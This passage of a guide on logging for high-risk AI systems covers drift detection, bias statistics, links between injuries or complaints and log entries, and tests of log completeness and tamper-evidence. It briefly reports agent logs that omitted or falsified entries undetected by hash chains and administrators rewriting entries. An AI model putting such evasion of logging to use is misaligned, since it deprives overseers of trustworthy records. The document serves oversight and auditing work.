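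Combining the methods makes more sense. The company can have someone check 20 applications in an ordinary month, and several hundred from the affected group when the index or the override rate moves. It should keep the ordinary sample random because, as Noori and colleagues warn, logging only when something looks risky can miss a failure that develops slowly in routine cases.

### What hospitals found when they logged outcomes

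For some AI systems, the outcome is known soon after use. Noori and colleagues designed MedLog, a format with one record for each time a person or system uses a medical AI model. Each record has a field for the outcome, which another program can add later under the same identifier. They tested MedLog in four hospital systems.

Researchers in New York logged more than 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment, and the outcome of each was known on the day of the appointment. The model was not very accurate to begin with, with an AUC of 0.646, and its AUC fell by as much as 0.084 during severe weather. The researchers could not have explained the drop from the model's own log alone. They found the link by matching the records to an archive of weather warnings.

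The model's error was much larger for evening appointments than it was overall. It predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they had almost no effect on the average. Many were for women's health, and such appointments were rare at other times of day. An average like this can obscure errors that affect particular groups of people.

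Researchers in Bern logged an intensive care model that warns of circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last blood test rose from under two hours to over 22. A doctor could have read the falling score as a sign that the patient was improving. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about.

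Earlier tests on stored data had shown only a minor effect because they left out the moments when measurements were missing. Researchers found the fault by using the log to compare each prediction with the age of the data behind it. Similarly, if the hiring tool draws on an applicant's online profile, its log entry should include the date of the copy it read.

Outcomes can also be hard to interpret, as in the intensive care log. The probability of a new blood test within four hours was 74% after an alarm and 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted doctors to order tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. If alarms do lead to more tests, the model is changing its own future inputs.

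### Unannounced changes to language models

A company that rents a language model may not know when the provider changes it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to check. A program sends the same short prompt every hour and asks for one token and the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. Those probabilities vary a little between requests, so the program compares them with their usual range and looks for a lasting shift.

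The researchers tracked 189 connections to language models at 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 connections at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Users might expect these models to stay the same. Two of the providers declined to share details when asked, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method costs about $0.14 a year for each connection, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

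The test can detect a change but not whether the change did any harm. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider might have made, including fine-tuning the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, replacing it with a smaller copy or editing its standing instructions. The test works only if the provider reveals the token probabilities.

The company with the staff assistant could also test it every night on 100 tasks with known answers and log the results. If the hourly probabilities shift but the nightly score stays at 94, the change is probably harmless for those tasks. A drop to 81 would be a reason to stop the assistant from changing customer records until someone had investigated.

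Repeated answers to the same real question give a weaker signal of drift. At a hospital system in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that extracts facts from the records of patients with suspected sepsis. When the software sent the model the same question several times, the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% for questions about whether the patient had an infection. A fall in agreement over time could mean that the model or the notes have changed. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that the model is still performing well, because it can repeat the same mistake.

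### When a logged change points to a substantial modification

The AI Act requires the logs of a high-risk system to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Schnurr works through several changes to a hiring tool that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs:

| Change in the log | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The company adds attendance records and video analysis, and uses the tool to choose employees for promotion | Probably, unless the original assessment covered it |
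| The company uses the tool for every kind of vacancy | Unclear, because the broad purpose stays the same but more people are affected |
| The company retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| The company changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Unclear, even though the code and the training data stay the same |
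| The vendor installs a new language model that noticeably changes accuracy | Depends largely on whether the original assessment allowed for it |

If a system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider can therefore reduce later work by defining the first assessment broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count.

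*Record-Keeping* advises providers to list their planned changes before they decide what to log. Each log entry for a change could then cite the relevant item in that plan, and any entry that cites none would go to someone who can assess it. Changes to filters, connected tools and human oversight belong in the same log, since Schnurr says all of them can alter a system's risks.

If a change is a substantial modification, the result legally counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, the vendor normally does this itself. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, so good records of the change can save work.

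If the recruiting company made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and is responsible for the new assessment. The account name in the log entry may therefore determine which company is responsible. A recruiting company should ask which adjustments the vendor's assessment covers before it changes scoring weights on the vendor's settings page.

Drift alone is probably not a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the system, and only the world around it has changed. The provider still has to act if accuracy falls too far, since the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. But the usual remedy is to retrain the model, which does change the system. A vendor that expects to retrain every year should therefore include the retraining, with limits on how far accuracy may move, in its first assessment.

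The draft European logging standard lists changes in prediction accuracy among the events a log can record. It also describes traceability as the ability to verify from the logs that a system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market" (CEN-CENELEC). The entry "version 4.2.1" in the hiring tool's log isn't enough to verify this if a supplier has changed the language model the tool runs on.

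## How well logs reveal harm to health, safety and fundamental rights

The hiring tool may be discriminating against women even if the vendor can confirm that it is running the right version at its usual accuracy. A rejected woman's log entry would look like any other, with a readable CV, a score and a rank. To detect an unlawful pattern, someone has to compare many entries and know which applicants are women. Injuries are also hard to see in logs, because they usually happen outside the system, sometimes days after its last entry, and a hospital or an insurer records them.

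Some harm doesn't show up in any single organisation's log. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from the vendor pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection every time, more than chance would explain. Each employer could see only its own result, while the vendor had all ten.

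### Comparing the shortlisting rates of men and women

In one quarter the hiring tool handles 1,200 applications from women and 1,800 from men. The company shortlists 15% of the women and 20% of the men. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.75.

The company then has to check whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test that divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary if both groups had the same underlying chance of success:

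z = (0.20 − 0.15) / √[p(1 − p)(1/1,200 + 1/1,800)]

Here p, the shortlisting rate for everyone together, is 540 out of 3,000, or 18%, and z is about 3.5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 quarters. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance produces one only 5% of the time.

| Applications compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio | z |
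|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company, one quarter | 180 of 1,200 (15%) | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| One department, same quarter | 12 of 80 (15%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Whole company, a later year | 792 of 4,800 (16.5%) | 1,440 of 7,200 (20%) | 0.825 | 4.8 |

The department has the same ratio as the company, but chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. This doesn't show that the department treats women fairly. At these rates, the department would need about 950 applications for z to reach 1.96, which would take more than a year at 200 a quarter. If the company deletes its ranking entries after six months, it will never have enough of them at once. It should keep a record of how many men and women applied and how many of each it shortlisted, because percentages alone can't be combined later.

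### The four-fifths rule and its limits

The threshold most employers know comes from US guidelines issued in 1978. The EEOC, which enforces US law on discrimination at work, reproduces the current version (EEOC, 2024). Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Both 0.75 ratios in the table fall below this threshold.

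The guidelines treat the rule as a rough screen. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, which would probably excuse the department for now. A smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The later year in the table passes the four-fifths rule, but its z is 4.8, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, points out that the rule takes no account of sampling error, which makes it easy to enforce but prone to false alarms in small samples.

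The ratio also depends on which outcome the company counts. In the example quarter, it rejected 80% of the men and 85% of the women, a ratio of 0.94, which sounds harmless.

A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination. Under the US guidelines, an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it validly predicts job performance. EU law sets no fixed ratio. Under it, an apparently neutral criterion is unlawful if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. The recruiting company can still use four-fifths as an alert threshold if it also calculates z.

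The rule may not last in the United States, where it originated. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC plans to withdraw them and has sent its plan to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises employers to keep monitoring, because liability for this kind of discrimination doesn't depend on the guidelines.

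### Gaps that totals hide or create

pymetrics had checked its own results and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Its analysis combined applications for every position. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they did this: the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for running so many tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

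Totals can also create a gap that no department is responsible for. Suppose the company has only a warehouse and an office, and each shortlists men and women at exactly the same rate:

| | Shortlisting rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 25% | 100 of 400 | 300 of 1,200 |
| Office | 10% | 80 of 800 | 60 of 600 |
| Company | 18% | 180 of 1,200 (15%) | 360 of 1,800 (20%) |

The bottom row repeats the quarter with the ratio of 0.75. Women did worse overall because most of them applied to the office, where everyone's chances were lower. To allow for this, the company can work out how many women each department would have shortlisted at its rate for all applicants, then add up the differences between those numbers and the actual ones. Here the differences add up to zero. The same method helps with vacancies that have few applicants, because a shortfall of one woman in each of 50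 vacancies adds up to 50.

The company also needs to know where in the process a gap arises. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into reading the CV, turning its text into numbers, scoring, shortlisting and the final human decision. Suppose the tool recommends 16% of the women and 20% of the men, and the recruiter's overrides lower the women's rate to 15% but leave the men's unchanged. The tool then accounts for four percentage points of the five-point gap. The company can calculate this only if the log holds the tool's original ranking as well as the final list. Explaining the tool's share may be harder, because a vendor that builds on another firm's language model often lacks the technical information to explain it.

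### The rule on using sensitive data to detect bias

These comparisons need data, such as applicants' sex, that many organisations don't hold. Leaving sex out of a system doesn't prevent discrimination, because other data can stand in for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system predicts defaults from postcodes that correlate with racial origin. A hiring tool that marks down career breaks could disadvantage women in the same way, and this is harder to detect if the organisation hasn't recorded which applicants are women.

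The GDPR has stricter rules for some of these characteristics, which it calls special categories. They include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and the company needs a specific exception to use them. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) notes that discrimination law covers more characteristics than these categories. Sex and age are not special categories, so the company can use them under the ordinary GDPR rules.

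The AI Act provides one. Originally it applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced it in July 2026 with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the reason: a deployer's own actions can cause bias too. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the text in Osborne Clarke sets six conditions:

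- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
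- Its GDPR records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

Article 4a allows the recruiting company to look for bias but expressly does not require it to. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are already in force, so the company can rely on the article before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

Article 4a bans access by other parties, so a company that asks applicants about their ethnic origin under it apparently can't pass the answers to the vendor, even though the vendor is the one that can repair the model. The company could send totals instead. An auditor who works strictly on the company's instructions might not count as another party, but this is unclear from the article.

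### Surveys, proxies, outside auditors and test CVs

A voluntary survey is the most direct way to get group data. The company should ask when people apply, because applicants who have already been turned down may be less willing to answer, and it should keep the answers from the recruiter. The main weakness is low response rates. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. They expect their figures to understate the problem. If 40% of the hiring tool's applicants answered and the groups' selection rates stayed the same, z for the quarter would fall from 3.5 to 2.2.

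Some organisations estimate group membership from a proxy, such as a first name or an address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites Airbnb's use of proxies to look for discrimination, and a UK government body that considered them where direct collection isn't feasible. Errors in the proxy tend to make the gap between groups look smaller. If a program that guesses sex from first names randomly misclassifies one man in ten and one woman in ten, the ratio for the quarter rises from 0.75 to 0.80, which is the four-fifths threshold. Errors that aren't random can make the gap look smaller or larger. Using proxies doesn't avoid the GDPR, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic get the same protection as data that state it.

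An outside body can hold the group data instead. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes one arrangement in which a trusted third party keeps people's demographic details, with identifiers that link them to the organisation's results, and assesses the model. For the hiring tool, the third party could collect the details directly from applicants, receive pseudonymous rankings from the company and return only totals. This still depends on enough people answering, and it creates another store of personal data that someone could break into.

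The company can also test the tool without personal data, by sending it pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name and comparing the scores. *AgentFairBench* did this with 24 invented profiles. In one of its 34 comparisons, the ratio of selection rates fell below four-fifths, because a model selected 50% of the profiles under names typical of white men and 65% of the same profiles under names typical of Black women. These tests measure only the effect of the name. The company still needs the group comparison to see how the tool scores real women, whose careers may differ from men's.

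### Joining injuries to the system's entries

In AESIA's insulin example, the log records part of the outcome, the patient's blood glucose after each dose. But if the patient later collapses at home, the ambulance service and the hospital record the collapse, and neither has access to the device's log.

Suppose 30 patients in a year need hospital treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. An investigator with lawful access to the hospital records and device logs matches each admission to a device and finds the last dose before it. In 18 of the 30 cases, the system had calculated that dose from a glucose reading more than 20 minutes old. To interpret that figure, she needs to know how often the system uses such old readings when nothing goes wrong. If it does so for 5% of all doses, she would expect one or two such cases among the 30, so 18 points strongly to a fault. She could not have calculated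 the 5% from a log that recorded only alarms.

The hospital also has to record which device the patient used, but doctors may not think to ask. Its records show when the patient arrived, which can be hours after the collapse, so the investigator should decide how far back to search before she looks at the results. Otherwise she could keep widening the search until she found something suspicious.

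Near misses are hazardous situations that injure nobody. They can reveal a pattern of danger sooner than injuries do, because they are usually much more common. For example, a patient may notice that the dose a device proposes is far too large and cancel it. The device has to record the cancelled dose and, if possible, the reason, because a log of only completed doses would omit the near miss.

One fatal crash shows that a log can explain a lot about a failure but helps little if nobody acts on earlier signs. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board established from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her then kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change the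 software disregarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

Five days before the crash in Tempe, an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, emailed colleagues that a car had been damaged nearly every other day that February. Uber also filmed its drivers, but investigators found that managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The driver in the crash had been looking at her phone. An alert for objects whose classification kept changing might have exposed the software fault during earlier tests, but only if someone had thought to create it and had time to follow it up.

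Wrong advice from the staff assistant can also injure people. If a warehouse worker is hurt after following its advice about mixing cleaning products, the company may record the injury in its accident book without connecting it to the assistant. The company could add a question to the accident form asking whether anyone had consulted the assistant. If it keeps the full text of ordinary answers for only a week, the form has to reach the system's owner before the answer is deleted.

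### Complaints, appeals and reversals as events

For many other rights, the best sign of harm is a complaint. Organisations often keep complaints in a separate customer service system, where nobody can link them to the AI output that caused them. Logging each complaint as an event, with the number of the original decision, makes that link possible.

| Right | Event to log | Pattern worth investigating |
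|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A customer reports that an email from the assistant contained someone else's details | Several reports involve the same document or access setting |
| Due process | An applicant asks for an explanation or a review, and a named person answers | Requests go unanswered, or reviews never change a result |
| Access to benefits | A public body stops a payment, then restores it after an appeal | Many reversals share one reason, or take months |

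The log entry for each objection should include the dates of the objection and the answer, the reason given and the result. The delay itself can cause harm, since a family that gets its benefit back after eight months may already have lost its home. An upheld complaint can also trigger a reporting duty, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

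Reversal rates cover only the decisions that people complain about. The company turns down about 9,800 applicants a year. Suppose that 40 complain and it upholds ten of the complaints. It can't apply that rate of one in four to all rejections, because people who complain usually have some reason to suspect a mistake. There may also be mistakes among the rejections that nobody complained about. As with override rates, the company needs a random sample to estimate the total.

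The reversal of a decision is most useful when it leads the organisation to look for other people with the same problem. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a fairly simple automated system, calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, even if they had earned it in a few months. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that this method couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, though an appeal could have led to a published ruling, and it kept using the method until late 2019. A log of the reason for each reversal would have shown that the fault was in the calculation the scheme applied to everyone.

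### People who leave no entry

The hiring tool's log starts when an application arrives, so it contains nothing about a woman who never saw the advertisement, or who gave up because the upload page didn't work with her screen reader. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements. An employer that advertised on Facebook could have treated every applicant equally and still received few applications from one sex.

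Comparing the applicants with the people who could have applied gives some idea of who is missing. Women sent 1,200 of the quarter's 3,000 applications. If half of the qualified people in the area are women, and they would otherwise apply as often as men, about 600 women are missing. Counting them as applicants who were not shortlisted would reduce the women's shortlisting rate from 15% to 10% and its ratio to the men's rate from 0.75 to 0.5. Women may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to the company, so this figure is only a reason to investigate. Under the US guidelines, a smaller gap in selection rates can count as adverse impact if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying.

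Some people who never finish an application can still be counted. The application page can record how many visitors start the form and where they stop, without recording who they are. If 30% of visitors give up at the upload step on one type of browser and 5% on the others, the page probably has a fault. The company can also ask its advertising platform how many men and women saw each vacancy. Targeted job advertising is a high-risk use under the Act, so the system that places the advertisements will need its own log. To learn about everyone else, the company has to ask outsiders, such as disability organisations, job centres and testers who try to apply.

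### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model's score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, staff received the highest-scoring applications without any explanation of why the model had picked them. A separate fraud team investigated whole groups of parents at once, including about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or told to repay the full benefit because of small errors, and many fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

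The authority had more group data than most employers. In May 2018 its systems still listed about 1.4 million people as having a second nationality. It also had records of applications, checks, repayment demands and objections. It could have used these to compare how often the model selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and how often a check then found a real error in each group. If checks had found errors less often among the non-Dutch applicants, that would have suggested the model was selecting them too readily. Logs weren't needed to discover that citizenship affected the score, because the designers had included it as a factor.

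Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that parents who couldn't prove part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. A table of decisions reversed on appeal would therefore have been a poor warning, because it would have made many of the harshest demands look correct.

The staff who used the scores were looking for errors and fraud by parents, but others looked at how the authority treated those parents. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards the families from the childminding agency and should compensate them, but her memo became public only in October 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same families in August 2017. Journalists and members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. In July 2020 the data protection regulator found that the authority's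 use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. When parents obtained their files in late 2019, some found that officials had blacked out many pages.

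## How to test and document that the logs are complete and reliable

The comparison of shortlisting rates works only if the log contains every application. In the example quarter, the hiring tool's log held entries for 1,200 women, of whom the company shortlisted 180, or 15%. If a fault lost the entries for 300 women the company had rejected, the rate would rise to 20%, the same as the men's. The remaining 900 entries would all be correct, so an auditor could find the fault only by comparing the log with a source outside it.

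### How logs fail

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing entries | The assistant saves entries in the background and crashes before it has written the last few |
| Wrong clocks | One server runs two minutes slow, so an email seems to leave before the employee approves it |
| Lost links | The assistant passes a task to another service without the run number, and nobody can join the two halves |
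| Full storage | The disk fills up, and the logging component discards entries |
| Silent change after an update | The vendor renames the field "score", and the log keeps recording the old field, now empty |
| Later alteration | An administrator edits an entry before an audit |

Several of these are easy to cause by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) mentions Open Policy Agent, a program that checks whether other software may take an action. The program holds log entries in memory before sending them on, and drops the oldest when it reaches its memory limit. The builders of a gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue lost data in live use without warning.

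A timestamp without a time zone can be ambiguous even if the clock is accurate. Clocks in most of Europe went back an hour on 25 October 2026, so an entry stamped 02:30 that day could refer to either of two moments an hour apart.

### Causing each event on purpose

In the first test, a tester causes each of the events that the organisation chose through its risk analysis and checks that the right log entry appears. For the hiring tool's eight events, she would hold back the nightly file, submit a CV in Polish, change a ranking setting, and so on. She should use a test copy of the system, or clearly marked test applications that the company keeps out of real rankings and statistics.

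She should write down the values she expects before she opens the log. An entry with the wrong application number or an empty score counts as a failure, so the test catches silent changes after an update. She should also test both sides of each limit. The tool should write an entry when it extracts 149 words from a full page, but not when it extracts 150.

The checking program also needs to be tested, because a program that has never reported a missing entry may be unable to find one. The tester can delete a test entry, or switch off one trigger, and see whether the program reports the missing entry.

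### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the tester causes 300 events and finds all 300 entries. The log could still miss some events. If it misses a share p of them at random, the chance that 300 tests reveal no miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The rule of three used for misuse gives the same limit (3/300). If one of the 300 entries were missing, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, and the team would have a fault to investigate.

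A 1% miss rate would mean up to ten missing entries a month for the hiring tool and 1,000 for the staff assistant's prompts. For the assistant, the company might prefer 3,000 tests, which support a limit of about 0.1% on the miss rate. A script could run them overnight.

The limit holds only for the types of event tested, in the proportions tested. Testing with 300 unreadable CVs provides no evidence about whether the log records overrides. If the tester divides 300 tests evenly among the hiring tool's eight types of event, each type gets 37 or 38 tests, and the limit for each type is about 8%. The tests also need to vary, because submitting the same CV 300 times is closer to one test than to 300.

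### Comparing the log with another record

Reconciliation compares the log with a second record of the same activity. It covers real use, whereas planned tests cover only the situations that the tester thought of. The simplest form compares totals. If the company's applicant database received 1,000 applications in November, the log should hold 1,000 original ranking entries.

Equal totals can hide errors, though. Three applications might have no entry while three others have two each. The company should therefore match application numbers in both directions, checking that every application has exactly one original ranking entry and that every such entry has an application. It should wait an hour or so before comparing them, or applications that arrive during the check will look like errors.

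Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that the second record should come from a component that neither the AI agent nor the team running it controls. In one invented example, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two records shows that something is wrong, but finding the cause takes further evidence, such as which program connected to the mail server.

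In another example, an email's log entry lacks the number that links it to other records, and a storage migration has destroyed the log of approvals for that hour. Zhao would call it "undecidable" whether anyone approved the email. The missing approval record is a fault in record-keeping and does not prove that nobody gave approval.

The company can check the staff assistant's logged emails and record changes against the mail server and the customer database, but no such record exists for a drafted letter that the employee copies into another program. For the prompts behind these drafts, the company could compare the number of requests in its log with the number on the model provider's bill, which would at least reveal a large loss of log entries.

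### Load, crashes and full storage

A log that is complete under light load may lose entries when the system is busy or failing. Shaw tested this on software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. The software writes each decision to a database before it answers, and refuses the request if it cannot write. Shaw sent it 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. After 20 seconds, Shaw caused a fault such as a database crash, a broken network connection or a full disk. Each request had a unique number, and the sending program kept its own record of the answers.

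The tests covered 13 kinds of fault, with five runs of each and five runs without a fault, and made a total of 155,946 requests. Every decision that the sending program received had exactly one log entry. When storage filled up, the software kept running for a few seconds until it had used the remaining space, then refused every request until Shaw freed some.

Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Over five crashes, the log lost seven decisions that the software had already sent out, at least one in each crash. A company should therefore ask its vendor which setting it uses, because confirming entries early is faster and looks no different until a crash.

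Shaw warns against applying the rule of three to the 125,112 decisions that came back, because losses happen in the fraction of a second around a fault and most faults had only five runs. That calculation would give a loss rate below 0.0024%. An organisation that worries about crashes has to base its estimate on the number of crashes tested, not the number of requests. By the same arithmetic as before, five crashes without a loss are compatible with a system that loses data in up to 45% of crashes.

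The tests also produced surplus entries. The log recorded decisions for 287 requests that never received an answer. Another 4,548 requests received answers only after the two-second limit, when an agent would have stopped waiting. An entry showing that the assistant had permission to send an email is therefore weak evidence that it sent one. In a further test, 65 actions each left two records.

Safe logging also limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second over five repetitions, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The generous estimate of a million steps a day for the staff assistant is about 35 a second over an eight-hour day, with higher peaks. If every step needed its own permission entry, a system like this might not keep up, so the company should test its own set-up at perhaps twice the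 load of its busiest hour.

Before the test with full storage, the organisation has to decide what the system should do when it can't write an entry. The hiring tool can stop, because a ranking can wait an hour. An insulin pump should keep dosing when its memory is full, because stopping could harm the patient. It should store a few essential values in reserved memory and mark the period for which the full log is missing. The tester should then check that the mark appears.

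### Checking redaction and reconstructing a decision

To test redaction, the tester enters prompts with invented names, addresses and account numbers, then searches for them everywhere they might have been copied, including error messages, search indexes and backups. She should include misspelt names and the languages employees use. She should also check that the filter leaves the information an investigator needs, such as whether a new delivery address matched the customer's email.

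The last test is whether someone outside the team can reconstruct a past decision using only the log and its documentation. For the hiring tool, she would try to establish what text the tool read, which version scored it, where it ranked the applicant, what the recruiter changed and who made the final decision. The team then compares her account with the original records and notes every question she couldn't answer.

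The team should pick the decision at random from the applicant database, because a sample from the log could never include a decision that the log had missed. An older case is a better test than one from last week, because the log entry contains only a pointer to the CV, and someone may have since moved or deleted the file.

### When to repeat each test

| Test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Cause each event | After every new version or change of settings, and whenever someone adds a trigger |
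| Reconcile the log with another record | Daily for the staff assistant, weekly for the hiring tool |
| Compare the clocks | Continuously by software, with a manual check when the clocks change in March and October |
| Load, crashes and full storage | Before launch, once a year, and after a change of storage or a large rise in use |
| Redaction | Every three months, and after a change to the filter or the arrival of a new language or type of data |
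| Reconstruct a past decision | Every six months, and after a change of vendor or storage |

These intervals are suggestions for the two examples, and an insulin pump would need shorter ones. A vendor may also update its software without telling its customers. The recruiting company can guard against this by submitting one test application a week and checking the log entry it produces.

### A hash chain with three entries

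None of these tests reveals whether someone altered an entry afterwards. For that, many systems use a hash chain. It uses the same kind of hash function as the pseudonyms, because in practice any change to a text gives it a different code. Each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses SHA-256, a standard function whose codes are usually written as 64 characters, and begins with a fixed starting value. A toy function is easier to follow: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. With a starting value of 50, three entries from the hiring tool give:

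| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool places the applicant at rank 31 | 7 × 50 + 31 = 381 | 81 |
| 2. The recruiter moves her to rank 8 | 7 × 81 + 8 = 575 | 75 |
| 3. The recruiter closes the vacancy with 12 people on the shortlist | 7 × 75 + 12 = 537 | 37 |

Suppose an administrator later changes rank 31 to 13 to make the tool look better. The first calculation now gives 63 instead of 81, and a checking program reports the mismatch. If the administrator also changes the first hash to 63, the second calculation gives 49 instead of 75. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then need a hash of 79.

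An administrator with full access could recalculate all three hashes as 63, 49 and 55, and the altered chain would pass the check. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 37, could detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, therefore lets its operator copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people must still trust the operator if the log is entirely under the operator's control. The hiring tool's vendor could email the final hash to the recruiting company every night.

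A copy of the final hash also shows whether the newest entries are missing. Without it, entries 1 and 2 look like a complete chain even if later entries have been lost. In Shaw's weakened set-up, the seven lost decisions were at the ends of their chains, and every chain still passed its checks.

A copy of the hash cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the recruiter's override produces no entry, the closing of the vacancy comes directly after the ranking in the log and gets the hash 79. The two-entry chain is valid, and the hash in the outside copy is also 79. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a common definition under which a tamper-evident log makes later changes, deletions or gaps detectable. This definition overstates how well such a log detects gaps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), by contrast, lists completeness as something its own tamper-evident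 log is not meant to guarantee.

Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28. A chain can show that the entries have not changed since someone outside copied the hash, but not that they were true or complete.

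Numbering each request on arrival, in a component separate from the logger, makes missing entries detectable. If request 4,017 is not logged, the log skips from 4,016 to 4,018. This gap would not appear if the logger assigned the numbers as it wrote entries, because a missed event would not use up a number.

Hash chains also make deletion harder, because removing old entries breaks the links. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but leaves the rest of each row in place, so the chain still passes its checks. The rows still show who did what and when, so they may remain personal data. A company that has to delete whole entries could start a new chain each month and delete each chain once the retention period for all its entries has ended.

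### What the documentation should contain

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists 14 items on logging to include in the system's technical documentation where they apply. The table groups these items and adds examples for the hiring tool.

| Group | What the draft requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criteria | Reasons for treating events as relevant and for logging them; interaction with human controllers and automated monitoring | The tool logs CVs in untested languages because their scores are unreliable |
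| Frequency | Recommended frequency and scope of monitoring and logging | One entry for each ranking; a monthly comparison of shortlisting rates |
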